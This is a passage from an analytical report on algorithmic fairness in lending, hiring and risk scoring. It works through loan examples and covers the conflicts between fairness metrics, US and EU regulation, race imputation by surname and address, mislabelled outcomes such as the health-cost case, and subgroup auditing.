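Suppose the invented lender operates in Colorado. An applicant in group A who would have repaid could find out that software influenced the decision to refuse her, correct a wrong income figure and ask for a person to review the decision. She would not find out that the tool refuses 20% of the applicants in her group who would have repaid, compared with 5% in the other group, and the law doesn't require the lender to calculate those rates. Developers must tell their customers about known risks, but a developer who never tests for disparities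 will know of fewer risks to report.

Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws still apply. The new law confirms that developers and the companies that use their software can both be liable under those laws, in proportion to their fault. It also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party. Complying with the new procedures is no defence to a discrimination claim, so a company that wants to avoid one may still want to compare groups, though the new law doesn't require it to.

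### Accuracy, neutrality and other meanings of "bias"

Federal opposition to state AI laws has continued since Colorado's retreat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement naming Colorado's law as one that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological reasons. The FTC considers such a law invalid to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Public comments closed on 31 July.

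The FTC's proposal treats a company as deceiving consumers if it steers a system towards a goal they wouldn't expect. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, that includes complying with anti-discrimination law. A company might avoid the charge by disclosing what it had done. The FTC refers to Colorado's revised law, but its objection fits the 2024 version better, since the revised one contains no duty to make outputs fairer. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that even the 2024 law did not expressly require ideological bias.

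EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects as false the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The loan example suggests that the effect on accuracy depends on the method. In the random repair, the lender also approves eight of the applicants flagged in group B. Overall it refuses 120 more repayers and catches no more defaulters, so the number of applicants it misjudges rises from 280 to 400. Switching to the less discriminatory model leaves that number at 280. A rule that treats every correction as a loss of accuracy would therefore be wrong in some cases.

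An earlier executive order, from July 2025, uses "bias" in a different sense, to mean a political slant in what a model writes. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it treats the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output as an example of bias. If an engineer adjusts a chatbot so that half the surgeons in its stories are women, she has removed a bias by the standard of demographic parity but probably added one by the order's standard. The order doesn't apply to the loan tool, which produces no text. A vendor that advertises an "unbiased" model could be using either sense of the word, and a test for one kind of bias doesn't measure the other.

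### What a developer can safely change

A company that sells one hiring tool across the United States may have to satisfy both a state court that expects it to compare results by group and a federal agency that treats acting on the comparison as unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Measuring a gap is not in itself disparate treatment, but it creates a record that rejected applicants can cite if the company does nothing, and that people in the other group can cite as proof of motive if the company closes the gap. Some companies will probably choose not to measure gaps for this reason.

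Given this conflict, some methods of correction are easier to defend than others. Randomly refusing people in one group is the hardest to defend because it treats people differently by group. Choosing between equally accurate models is easier to defend because neither model uses group membership, but the Office could still object if the company's purpose was to change the racial balance. The safest correction is one the company would make whichever group it helped, such as dropping the ten-mile rule after finding that distance doesn't predict performance. A comparison between groups may have prompted the company to examine that rule, so it should also record the evidence that the rule was useless.

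## How far the metrics conflict in practice

A company that faces conflicting legal demands has more options if one model can satisfy several fairness metrics at once. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can satisfy certain combinations of these metrics exactly. But laws rarely require exact equality, and the four-fifths rule allows one group's selection rate to be up to one fifth lower than the highest group's. The company therefore needs to know how far its model must miss exact equality, and whether a more accurate model would come closer.

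### How base rates tie the error rates together

Chouldechova derived the conflict in the COMPAS dispute from a formula that follows directly from the definitions. Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, which is what predictive parity compares. In a group of N applicants, the loan tool flags FPR × (1 − p) × N repayers and TPR × p × N defaulters. By the definition of PPV, there are also (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged repayers for every flagged defaulter. Setting these two ratios equal and rearranging gives

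FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%, as in the original table. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from p/(1 − p), the odds of default.

Suppose the lender finds a tool with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. In group A it flags 400 defaulters and 25 repayers, so a refused applicant now has a 94% risk of default. In group B it flags 160 defaulters and 40 repayers, so a refused applicant has an 80% risk. The tool violates predictive parity, even though 75 more repayers in group A get a loan and nobody in group B loses one. A refused applicant in group B could still object that the lender turned her down on weaker evidence.

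The lender could instead hold the false positive rate at 5% and the predictive value at 80% in both groups, but it would then catch only 20% of group A's defaulters. It could not equalise the false positive rates at 20% while keeping the predictive value at 80%, because it would have to catch 320% of group B's defaulters.

The formula also splits the gap in COMPAS's errors into three factors that multiply together. On ProPublica's counts, Black defendants who did not reoffend were 1.91 times as likely as white ones to be flagged. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders (72% against 52%), which adds a factor of 1.38. Its flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants, which reduces the gap by a factor of 0.85. Northpointe could therefore have narrowed the gap by catching equal shares of Black and white reoffenders,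 but with predictive parity the ratio would still have been 1.63.

### The theorem for risk scores and its two exceptions

In their 2016 paper on risk scores, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

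The proof is short. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them default. The scores in a whole group therefore add up to its number of defaulters. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters, each the same in both groups. In the loan example,

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every repayer scores 0 and every defaulter scores 1. Any two unequal base rates give the same solution. With equal base rates, the two equations are identical and no longer require perfect prediction. A lender could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that would not help it choose borrowers. A more informative score might also meet them, depending on the data.

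The theorem applies however the scores are produced. A judge or loan officer who estimates risks faces the same limit, so a court can't avoid the conflict by going back to human judgement.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score meets the three conditions to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or the average score of people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε), where

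f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, so the loan example's gap of 0.30 would require defaulters to score about 0.9 on average. With a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules out anything in the example. Working through the two equations directly gives a stricter limit than the theorem, since defaulters would have to average at least 0.86 in both groups even with a 5% tolerance on each condition. With the detailed scores of 80%, 20% and 5% used earlier, defaulters average only 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B.

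### Demographic parity against equalised odds

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a different reason. A tool flags a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of each group. If both error rates are equal across groups, the shares flagged differ by

(base rate in A − base rate in B) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the tool flags defaulters and repayers at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example of the second case. Among a hypothetical bank's mortgage applicants, 10% of younger workers and 33% of experienced workers would repay on time. The bank's classifier preselects 30% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in each group, which satisfies both metrics but is no better than choosing at random. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry,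 advise organisations to compare base rates before relying on demographic parity.

The random repair in the first section satisfied equalised odds, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% in both groups. The lender refused 50% of group A and 32% of group B, which matches the gap of 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percentage points given by the formula. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the gap in refusals plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The repair's total equals that minimum, so no equally useful tool can have a lower total. To bring the refusal rates closer together, the lender must accept unequal error rates or a tool that is worse at telling defaulters from repayers.

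### A budget of unfairness

These theorems rule out exact equality but give only a rough idea of how much inequality must remain. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive the exact amount for scores that are globally calibrated, meaning that each score is right on average for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome,

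imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups' default rates among people with the same score. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between each person's score and their outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. The last term is group A's share of defaulters minus its share of repayers. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

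Applying this to the loan tool means giving everyone it flags one score and everyone else another. Overall, 560 of the 700 flagged applicants would default, so their score is 0.8, and 140 of the 1,300 cleared applicants would default, so their score is 0.108. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.118. Group A makes up 71% of defaulters and 38% of repayers, a difference of 0.33, so the budget is about 0.039.

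The tool's miscalibration and imbalance both come from gaps between the two groups. Among cleared applicants, 20% default in group A and 5% in group B. Multiplying this gap of 0.15 by a weight of 0.154, which reflects how many people the tool clears and how evenly they are divided between the groups, gives a miscalibration of 0.023. Among applicants who repay, the groups' false positive rates also differ by 0.15. A flag raises a person's score by 0.69, so the groups' average scores differ by 0.104. The weight is again 0.154, which gives an imbalance of 0.016.

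| | Original tool | Random repair | Tool with half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants misjudged, of 2,000 | 280 | 400 | 140 |
| Imbalance | 0.0160 | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0231 | 0.0496 | 0.0115 |
| Total budget | 0.0391 | 0.0496 | 0.0213 |

The repair removes all the imbalance but more than doubles the miscalibration. It also makes the tool less accurate, so the total grows. The last column assumes a tool that halves every error count in the original table, which cuts the budget nearly in half.

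Accuracy has this effect because the applicants alone determine the difference in group share, so the model can change the budget only through its errors. Default is more common in group A. If the scores don't fully reflect that difference, group A defaults more often than group B at the same score, which is miscalibration. If they do, an imperfect score must use information that merely correlates with default. Some repayers in group A resemble defaulters in that information, so they get higher scores than repayers in group B, which is imbalance. A perfect score depends only on the outcome, so neither gap arises.

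Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data. As they gave their models more information, accuracy improved and the total shrank as predicted. Standard fairness methods from two widely used software packages tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and they also increased the total.

Individual gaps can be large even when the budget is small, because terms with opposite signs cancel. For example, a score that is too harsh on group A's repayers and too lenient on its defaulters could have almost no net imbalance, so an examiner still has to check each gap separately.

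The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is an amount rather than a yes or no. Suppose a lender wants to predict what fraction of a loan each applicant will repay, and all fractions are equally common. Its score shows only whether the fraction will be above or below one half. Group B makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but within each half, repayment fractions are distributed the same way in both groups. The score is then calibrated in both groups and gives people with the same outcome the same score, even though it does not predict exact fractions and the groups' averages differ. Few real populations will divide this neatly.

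### Limits on accuracy

It may not be possible to make a model more accurate. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) gives three reasons why a model may serve one group worse than another: some outcomes are inherently uncertain, small groups have too few records, and the type of model may be too simple to capture a group's pattern. More data can help with small groups, and a more flexible model can capture more complex patterns, but neither can remove inherent uncertainty.

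In the loan example, the tool misjudges 20% of group A and 8% of group B. If such uncertainty meant that nobody could do better than 20% in group A, a lender required to equalize error rates would have to misjudge 20% of group B too, as the random repair does. A single metric causes this loss of accuracy, without any conflict between definitions.

Than also argues that learning from limited data makes disparity unavoidable even when a perfect rule exists. The proof is less convincing, because it shows only that the expected ratio of the two groups' errors can be forced to at least 1/4. That bound allows a ratio of 1, which would mean equal treatment.

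### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of metrics is enough to establish that a system is fair, a result they call the Pokémon theorem. It holds even when base rates are equal.

Each item on the checklist compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, who earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000. Group A has 250 people at each level. Group B has 400 at the lowest level, 400 at the highest and 100 at each of the two middle levels. The average income is $50,000 in both groups, and half of each group earns more than that, so a checklist with only these two items would show no difference. But a lender that required an income of at least $70,000 would accept 25% of group A and 40% of group B.

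Adding that cut-off to the checklist would expose this difference, but with a fifth income level the groups could differ in another way that still passes every item. In general, m items, together with the requirement that the shares add up to one, impose m + 1 equations on how the groups may differ. With m + 2 levels, some difference always satisfies them all. Real data such as incomes and payment histories can take so many values that no finite list rules out every difference. For any two groups whose data differ, Matsui Smola and Smola also construct a further criterion that the groups fail even though they pass the whole list.

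Applying this mathematics to fairness assumes that any remaining difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness. That is a very broad notion of unfairness, because two groups of borrowers will almost always differ in something, such as age or the month in which they apply, and many such differences have no effect on any decision. If the lender in the example never uses a cut-off of $70,000, the hidden difference in incomes may not matter. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

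They also acknowledge that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria. For a yes-or-no loan tool, the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives in each group determine every group metric based on decisions and outcomes. A regulator that names its metrics in advance can therefore check them all, apart from sampling error. The theorem is a good objection to a vendor's claim that passing a checklist proves its product is fair in every respect, but it gives no reason to think that a bank can't comply with a specific rule.

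The premise is also too narrow in some ways. A tool that used group membership directly could be unfair even if two groups had identical data, but the theorem excludes such tools. It also doesn't cover individual or causal definitions of fairness.

A few well-chosen criteria may capture most of the difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much of that difference remained after satisfying the best possible criteria, which are the directions in which the data vary most, not the familiar metrics. In the COMPAS data, satisfying two of these criteria left a difference between Black and white defendants that was too small to measure.

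### How often approximate compliance is possible

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of the conflict between the metrics disappears if a regulator accepts differences of a few percentage points between groups in error rates and predictive values. In the paper's calculations, a margin of five points allowed many combinations of error rates and predictive values when the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20.

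The loan example has a gap of 30 points, and the original tool fails a five-point margin on false positives. Two other tools would pass:

| | Original tool | More accurate tool | Tool that flags few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 20%, 5% | 8.4%, 3.5% | 6%, 1.5% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 80% | 75%, 80% | 24%, 24% |
| Defaulters among those flagged, A and B | 80%, 80% | 90%, 85% | 80%, 80% |
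| Applicants misjudged, of 2,000 | 280 | 235 | 574 |

The more accurate tool would be an improvement, if the lender could build it. The tool that flags few people passes mainly because it refuses only 210 applicants, which keeps all its false positive rates low. Repayers in group A are still four times as likely as those in group B to be refused, and the lender approves 532 people who will default. A margin in percentage points is therefore easier for tools that flag few people to meet. A regulator that cares about relative risk would also have to limit the ratio between the groups' false positive rates.

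The choice of metrics matters too. A rule could combine equalised odds with equal accuracy instead of predictive parity, and Bell and colleagues calculate how much room that leaves. If the base rates differ by g and each metric may differ by γ, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can satisfy the margins is

4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

With a five-point margin, the figure is 56% for the loan example's 30-point gap and 100% for a 10-point gap. The random repair shows why the combination is possible. Its false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, so its accuracy is 80% in each group regardless of the base rate.

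Bell and colleagues then examined five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes and American census records. They formed 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute or similar characteristic. For each pairing, they checked whether a tool could produce a list of flagged people, 30% of them flagged wrongly, while keeping both error rates and the predictive value close across groups. This was possible for at least one list length in 29 of the 32 pairings.

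The size of the gap in base rates only partly predicted whether a list would work. For travel times in New York, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, and lists covering between 5% and 55% of people worked. For a Ukrainian-language exam, base rates were only 4% for girls and 11% for boys, yet no list worked. Bell and colleagues found more solutions when base rates were near 50%. One possible reason is that Chouldechova's formula depends on odds, which increase 1.5 times when a base rate goes from 40% to 50% but 2.25 times when it goes from 10% to 20%. Combining attributes, such as race and sex, usually widens the largest gap between groups and leaves fewer solutions.

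Bell and colleagues chose the lists using the recorded outcomes, which no tool has in advance. Their results show that near-equality is mathematically possible in most of these datasets, but leave open whether or how anyone could train a model that achieves it on new people.

### Threshold adjustment in eight tests

Tests of trained models show how much can go wrong when a mathematical fairness method is put into a working tool. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one repair, an open-source program called ThresholdOptimizer, to models from eight domains, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The program sets separate cut-offs for each group, partly at random, much as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed. Two of the eight tests used the same data, so there were seven independent sources.

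Narla set the program to satisfy demographic parity and measured the largest gap between groups in the share of positive predictions. These results are for gradient boosting, a common type of model. The COMPAS and census figures leave out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data.

| | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.351 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS | 0.361 | 0.200 |
| Census income | 0.302 | 0.078 |
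| Student performance | 0.237 | 0.215 |
| Health care | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| Consumer loans | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Agricultural loans | 0.009 | 0.031 |

Across all types of model, the repair reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was above 0.2. Four of the five failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the highest and lowest group depended on them. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the repair reduced the gap in 13 of 14 cases. The remaining failure came from a model that had almost memorised its training data, and the failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records. Where the original gap was below 0.05, the repair widened it in three of four cases.

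A narrower gap between groups can still be a bad result. On the consumer loan data, borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes were 2.8 times as likely as those in the highest to be flagged as future defaulters. After the repair the ratio was 0.97, but the program achieved this by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, when only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that looked only at the ratio would have missed this rise. Part of it came from a change in the measure the program was set to maximise, and Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness constraint.

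Narla imposed one metric at a time, so these tests don't show whether a trained model can satisfy several together. Even one metric can be hard to achieve on new data. Among the groups large enough to measure, all three repaired COMPAS models still had gaps above 0.1, a limit researchers often use.

### When the conflict binds

The conflict is most severe when the odds of the outcome differ greatly between groups, prediction is poor, the tool flags many people and the rule allows only small differences between groups. It arises only if the rule requires a tool to satisfy metrics of different kinds. If a law requires only equalised odds, a lender can let predictive values differ between groups. Under such a law, the dispute over COMPAS would be about whether equalised odds was the right metric to require.

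When a firm says it can't satisfy two metrics, it may mean that doing so is mathematically impossible. An examiner can check this from the base rates, the permitted margins and the lowest acceptable true positive rate and predictive value. If the lender must catch at least 80% of defaulters in both groups with a predictive value of exactly 80%, its false positive rates will differ by at least 13.75 points, whichever model it uses. If the rule allows a higher predictive value, a more accurate model could meet a five-point margin, so the conflict would be avoidable.

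The firm may instead mean that it has looked for a suitable model and found none. Better evidence for that would be a record of the models it tried and their results on applicants whose data it did not use for training or setting cut-offs. The record should include the number of people in each group and the margin of error, because a gap based on eight defendants is weak evidence about whether a model is fair or whether a fair one is impossible. It should also show whether more information about the worse-served group improved the results.

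Both tests take the base rates as given. If biased arrests widened the gap between Broward County's recorded rates of 51% and 39%, part of the conflict over COMPAS comes from the records. Examining how outcomes were recorded could therefore matter more than searching for another model.

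## Whether the data a fairness check needs can be had

The table behind the loan example sorts applicants by group and by whether they would default. A real lender often has no record of an applicant's group, and its records of outcomes may be incomplete or measure the wrong thing.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

American lenders may not discriminate by race, but for most loans they may not ask applicants their race either. Mortgages are the main exception, because a separate law requires lenders to collect race and ethnicity. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) points out that credit card and car loan companies therefore have to show that they treat racial groups fairly without knowing who belongs to which. They may invite applicants to volunteer the information for compliance checks, but not everyone will answer.

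Regulators and firms usually fill the gap with an estimate. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of everyone in group A and 0.4% of everyone in group B. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.0006 for A and 0.0016 for B, so her chance of belonging to group A is 0.0006 divided by 0.0022, or about 27%. This calculation assumes that, within a group, surnames are unrelated to addresses, which is false wherever relatives live near each other.

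The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on this method in a 2013 case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million. Critics said the method exaggerated racial gaps, and Chen and colleagues worked out when it does so.

In their example, a richer neighbourhood has 70 residents from group B and 30 from group A, and a poorer one has the reverse. An analyst who knows only addresses can assign each person to their most likely group, so that all 100 people in the richer neighbourhood count as group B. She can also count each of them as 70% group B and 30% group A. The table compares the two methods. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the preference in the second.

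| Lender's policy | True gap in approval rates | Likeliest group | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer area, nobody in the poorer | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours group A by 10 points within each area | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours group B by 10 points within each area | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Assigning each person to their most likely group exaggerates the gap because the errors are related to the lending decision. Members of group A who live in the richer area get loans, but the analyst counts them as group B. Using probabilities instead avoids this error, but it gives a wrong estimate when the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently, and in the third row it hides part of the discrimination. Chen and colleagues checked both methods against reported race on about 17 million real mortgage applications.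 They found that assigning people to groups overstated the gaps and using probabilities understated them.

The analyst can't tell from her data which row she is in. Under the second policy, the lender approves 73 people in the richer area and 27 in the poorer one. Those totals fit any true gap from 14 points in group A's favour to 94 points in group B's. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that an auditor who has only estimates of people's groups can usually calculate a range for the disparity but not its value.

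In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for that person's postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by reported race, and $3.42 higher by estimated race. For Asian voters, using estimated race instead shrank the gap, from $2.04 to $1.77.

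The method labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white. Mixing the groups would by itself have shrunk the estimated gap to $1.71. But the method makes more of its mistakes in places where one group predominates, and insurers' prices also differ in those places, which raised the estimate above the true gap. Premiums in this dataset vary only by postcode, age and sex, so the test probably gives location more influence than it would have in a lender's files.

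Better name data helps some groups more than others. *ℓBISG* (2026), which uses lists of names compiled by a language model, estimated white and Black voters' party registration with less bias than the standard method in both Florida and North Carolina, but it did worse than that method for Hispanic and Asian voters in North Carolina. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) describes an error that better lists can't remove. A woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race looks, by surname, like a member of his group. If such women differ from others of their own race in the outcome under study, these errors bias the results.

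### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits most processing of data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. This prohibition does not cover age or sex, so a European firm can compare men with women far more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for detecting and correcting bias. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) notes that the exception applied only to high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. Only providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, could use it. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed widening the exception. Data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that data processing for this purpose should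 remain "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review.

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps that test but extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems. A city that scores applications for permits could now check its software for ethnic bias. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
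- The organisation pseudonymises the data, restricts access and does not let other parties see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

These safeguards make enforcement harder. A lender that deletes its ethnicity data after fixing a model has to collect it again to check a year later whether the fix still works, and the ban on sharing makes it hard for an outsider to repeat the test. The permission also doesn't require applicants to state their ethnicity.

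The permission already applies, but the duty to look for bias in high-risk systems doesn't yet. The amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

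### The end of American workforce reports

Since 1966, by contrast, American companies with at least 100 workers, and some smaller federal contractors, have had to report the makeup of their workforce each year by race, sex and job category. The reports cover more than 50 million people (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

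The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in favour of minorities, and that the agency can still subpoena such data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against ending the reports, said that doing so would make discrimination harder to prove. In July she had cited the agency's investigation of a California supermarket chain accused of excluding applicants who were not Hispanic. The reports showed that nearly all its workers were Hispanic, so the data can also support claims by people outside the usual minorities.

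The loss matters more for choosing whom to investigate than for testing software. The reports count people who already have jobs, but the four-fifths rule requires data on applicants. The 1978 guidelines separately direct employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group, so rescinding those guidelines would remove the more useful data for checking a hiring tool.

### A score that measured cost instead of illness

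Even if a firm knows everyone's group, it needs a trustworthy measure of outcomes to check for fairness. The best-known case of a bad measure comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors studied commercial software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. They obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the extra help.

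The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so the score was calibrated within groups for cost.

Obermeyer and his co-authors then compared patients' scores with their health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score. The software treated lower spending as better health, and Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had poorer access to care, and the study also pointed to lower trust in doctors. If equally sick patients had had equal priority, the Black share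 of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 18% to 47%.

The remedy was to change the outcome the model predicted. The researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 27% under the chronic-conditions model. The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the bias by 84%.

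This software would have passed an automated check against the recorded outcome. The researchers found the fault because the hospital had a second, better measure of need, and because they asked what the score was for. Lenders and courts seldom have such a measure.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender has no record of whether the people it refused would have repaid. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors called this the "selective labels" problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a recorded outcome, or label.

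Without the missing labels, the lender can tell very little about its errors. In group A it sees 400 repaid loans and 100 defaults. Any number of the 500 people it refused might have repaid, so the false positive rate could be anything from 0% to 56% (500 of 900). In group B it could be anything from 0% to 21% (200 of 960), so the lender can't tell which group has the higher rate. It can't calculate predictive parity at all, because that metric concerns only refused applicants. It can still calculate demographic parity, which may be one reason regulators rely on selection rates.

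One remedy is to lend to a few refused applicants chosen at random. If the lender approved 5% of those its tool flags, it would make 25 extra loans in group A and 10 in group B. On the earlier assumption of a $200 gain and a $300 loss, the 28 expected defaults and 7 repaid loans would cost it a net $7,000, or about 4% of its profit. But if 8 of the 10 borrowers in group B defaulted, the true default rate among those flagged in that group could plausibly be anything from 44% to 97%, so the lender would have to make such loans for years to get a precise estimate. Courts can't use this remedy, because it would mean releasing dangerous defendants at random.

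The bail study in the second section compared lenient judges with strict ones, a cheaper method that works only where similar cases reach different decision-makers by chance. Lenders can also check whether people they refused repaid loans from other lenders, but those loans had different terms, and some of the people refused got no loan anywhere.

### Trusting the records or assuming equality

Even complete and accurate records may not measure the quality a decision is meant to depend on. *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, a 2016 paper by Sorelle Friedler and co-authors, distinguishes that quality, such as financial reliability, from the data used in its place, such as past defaults. Nobody observes the quality itself, so anyone who uses the data has to assume something about how the two are related.

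Friedler and co-authors contrast two assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the records closely reflect the quality they are meant to measure, so a lender should treat people with similar records alike and accept any resulting gap between groups. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in that quality, so any difference in their records comes from how society treated them or how they were measured, and the lender should correct for it. A method designed for one assumption can be discriminatory if the other holds.

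The loan data fit two explanations. In the first, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are unreliable. In the second, only 200 people in each group are unreliable, and the other 300 defaults in group A result from employers' prejudice, as in the earlier example of counterfactual fairness. Both explanations produce base rates of 50% and 20%, so another million records of the same kind would not show which one is correct.

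Evidence from outside the dataset can make one explanation more believable. For instance, experiments with invented CVs can show that employers discriminate, and the blood tests in the health-care study showed that spending was a poor guide to illness. But such evidence also needs interpreting, and facts alone can't settle the choice. Even if prejudice caused the 300 extra defaults, the lender would still lose money on them, and somebody has to decide whether the lender or the applicants should bear that loss.

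### When subgroups become too small

Checking each attribute separately can miss discrimination against a combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) gives an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose the applicants who would repay are split equally among men in group A, women in group A, men in group B and women in group B. A lender wrongly refuses 20% of these men in group A and 20% of these women in group B, but none of the others. It has then wrongly refused 10% of the men, 10% of the women, 10% of group A and 10% of group B, so separate checks on sex and group find no difference.

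Checking every combination of traits soon leaves too few people in each subgroup to measure. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 subgroups. If the lender's 2,000 applicants were spread evenly, each subgroup would have 25 people, of whom about 16 would repay. At a false positive rate of 5%, the lender would expect to wrongly refuse fewer than one person per subgroup. If it tested all 80 subgroups with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would expect four false alarms even if the tool were perfectly fair.

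Kearns and co-authors don't list the subgroups one by one. They define a large family of them by simple rules, such as combinations of attributes, and have an algorithm search for the worst violation. For false positives, the measure is roughly

(subgroup's share of the population) × (its distance from the overall false positive rate)

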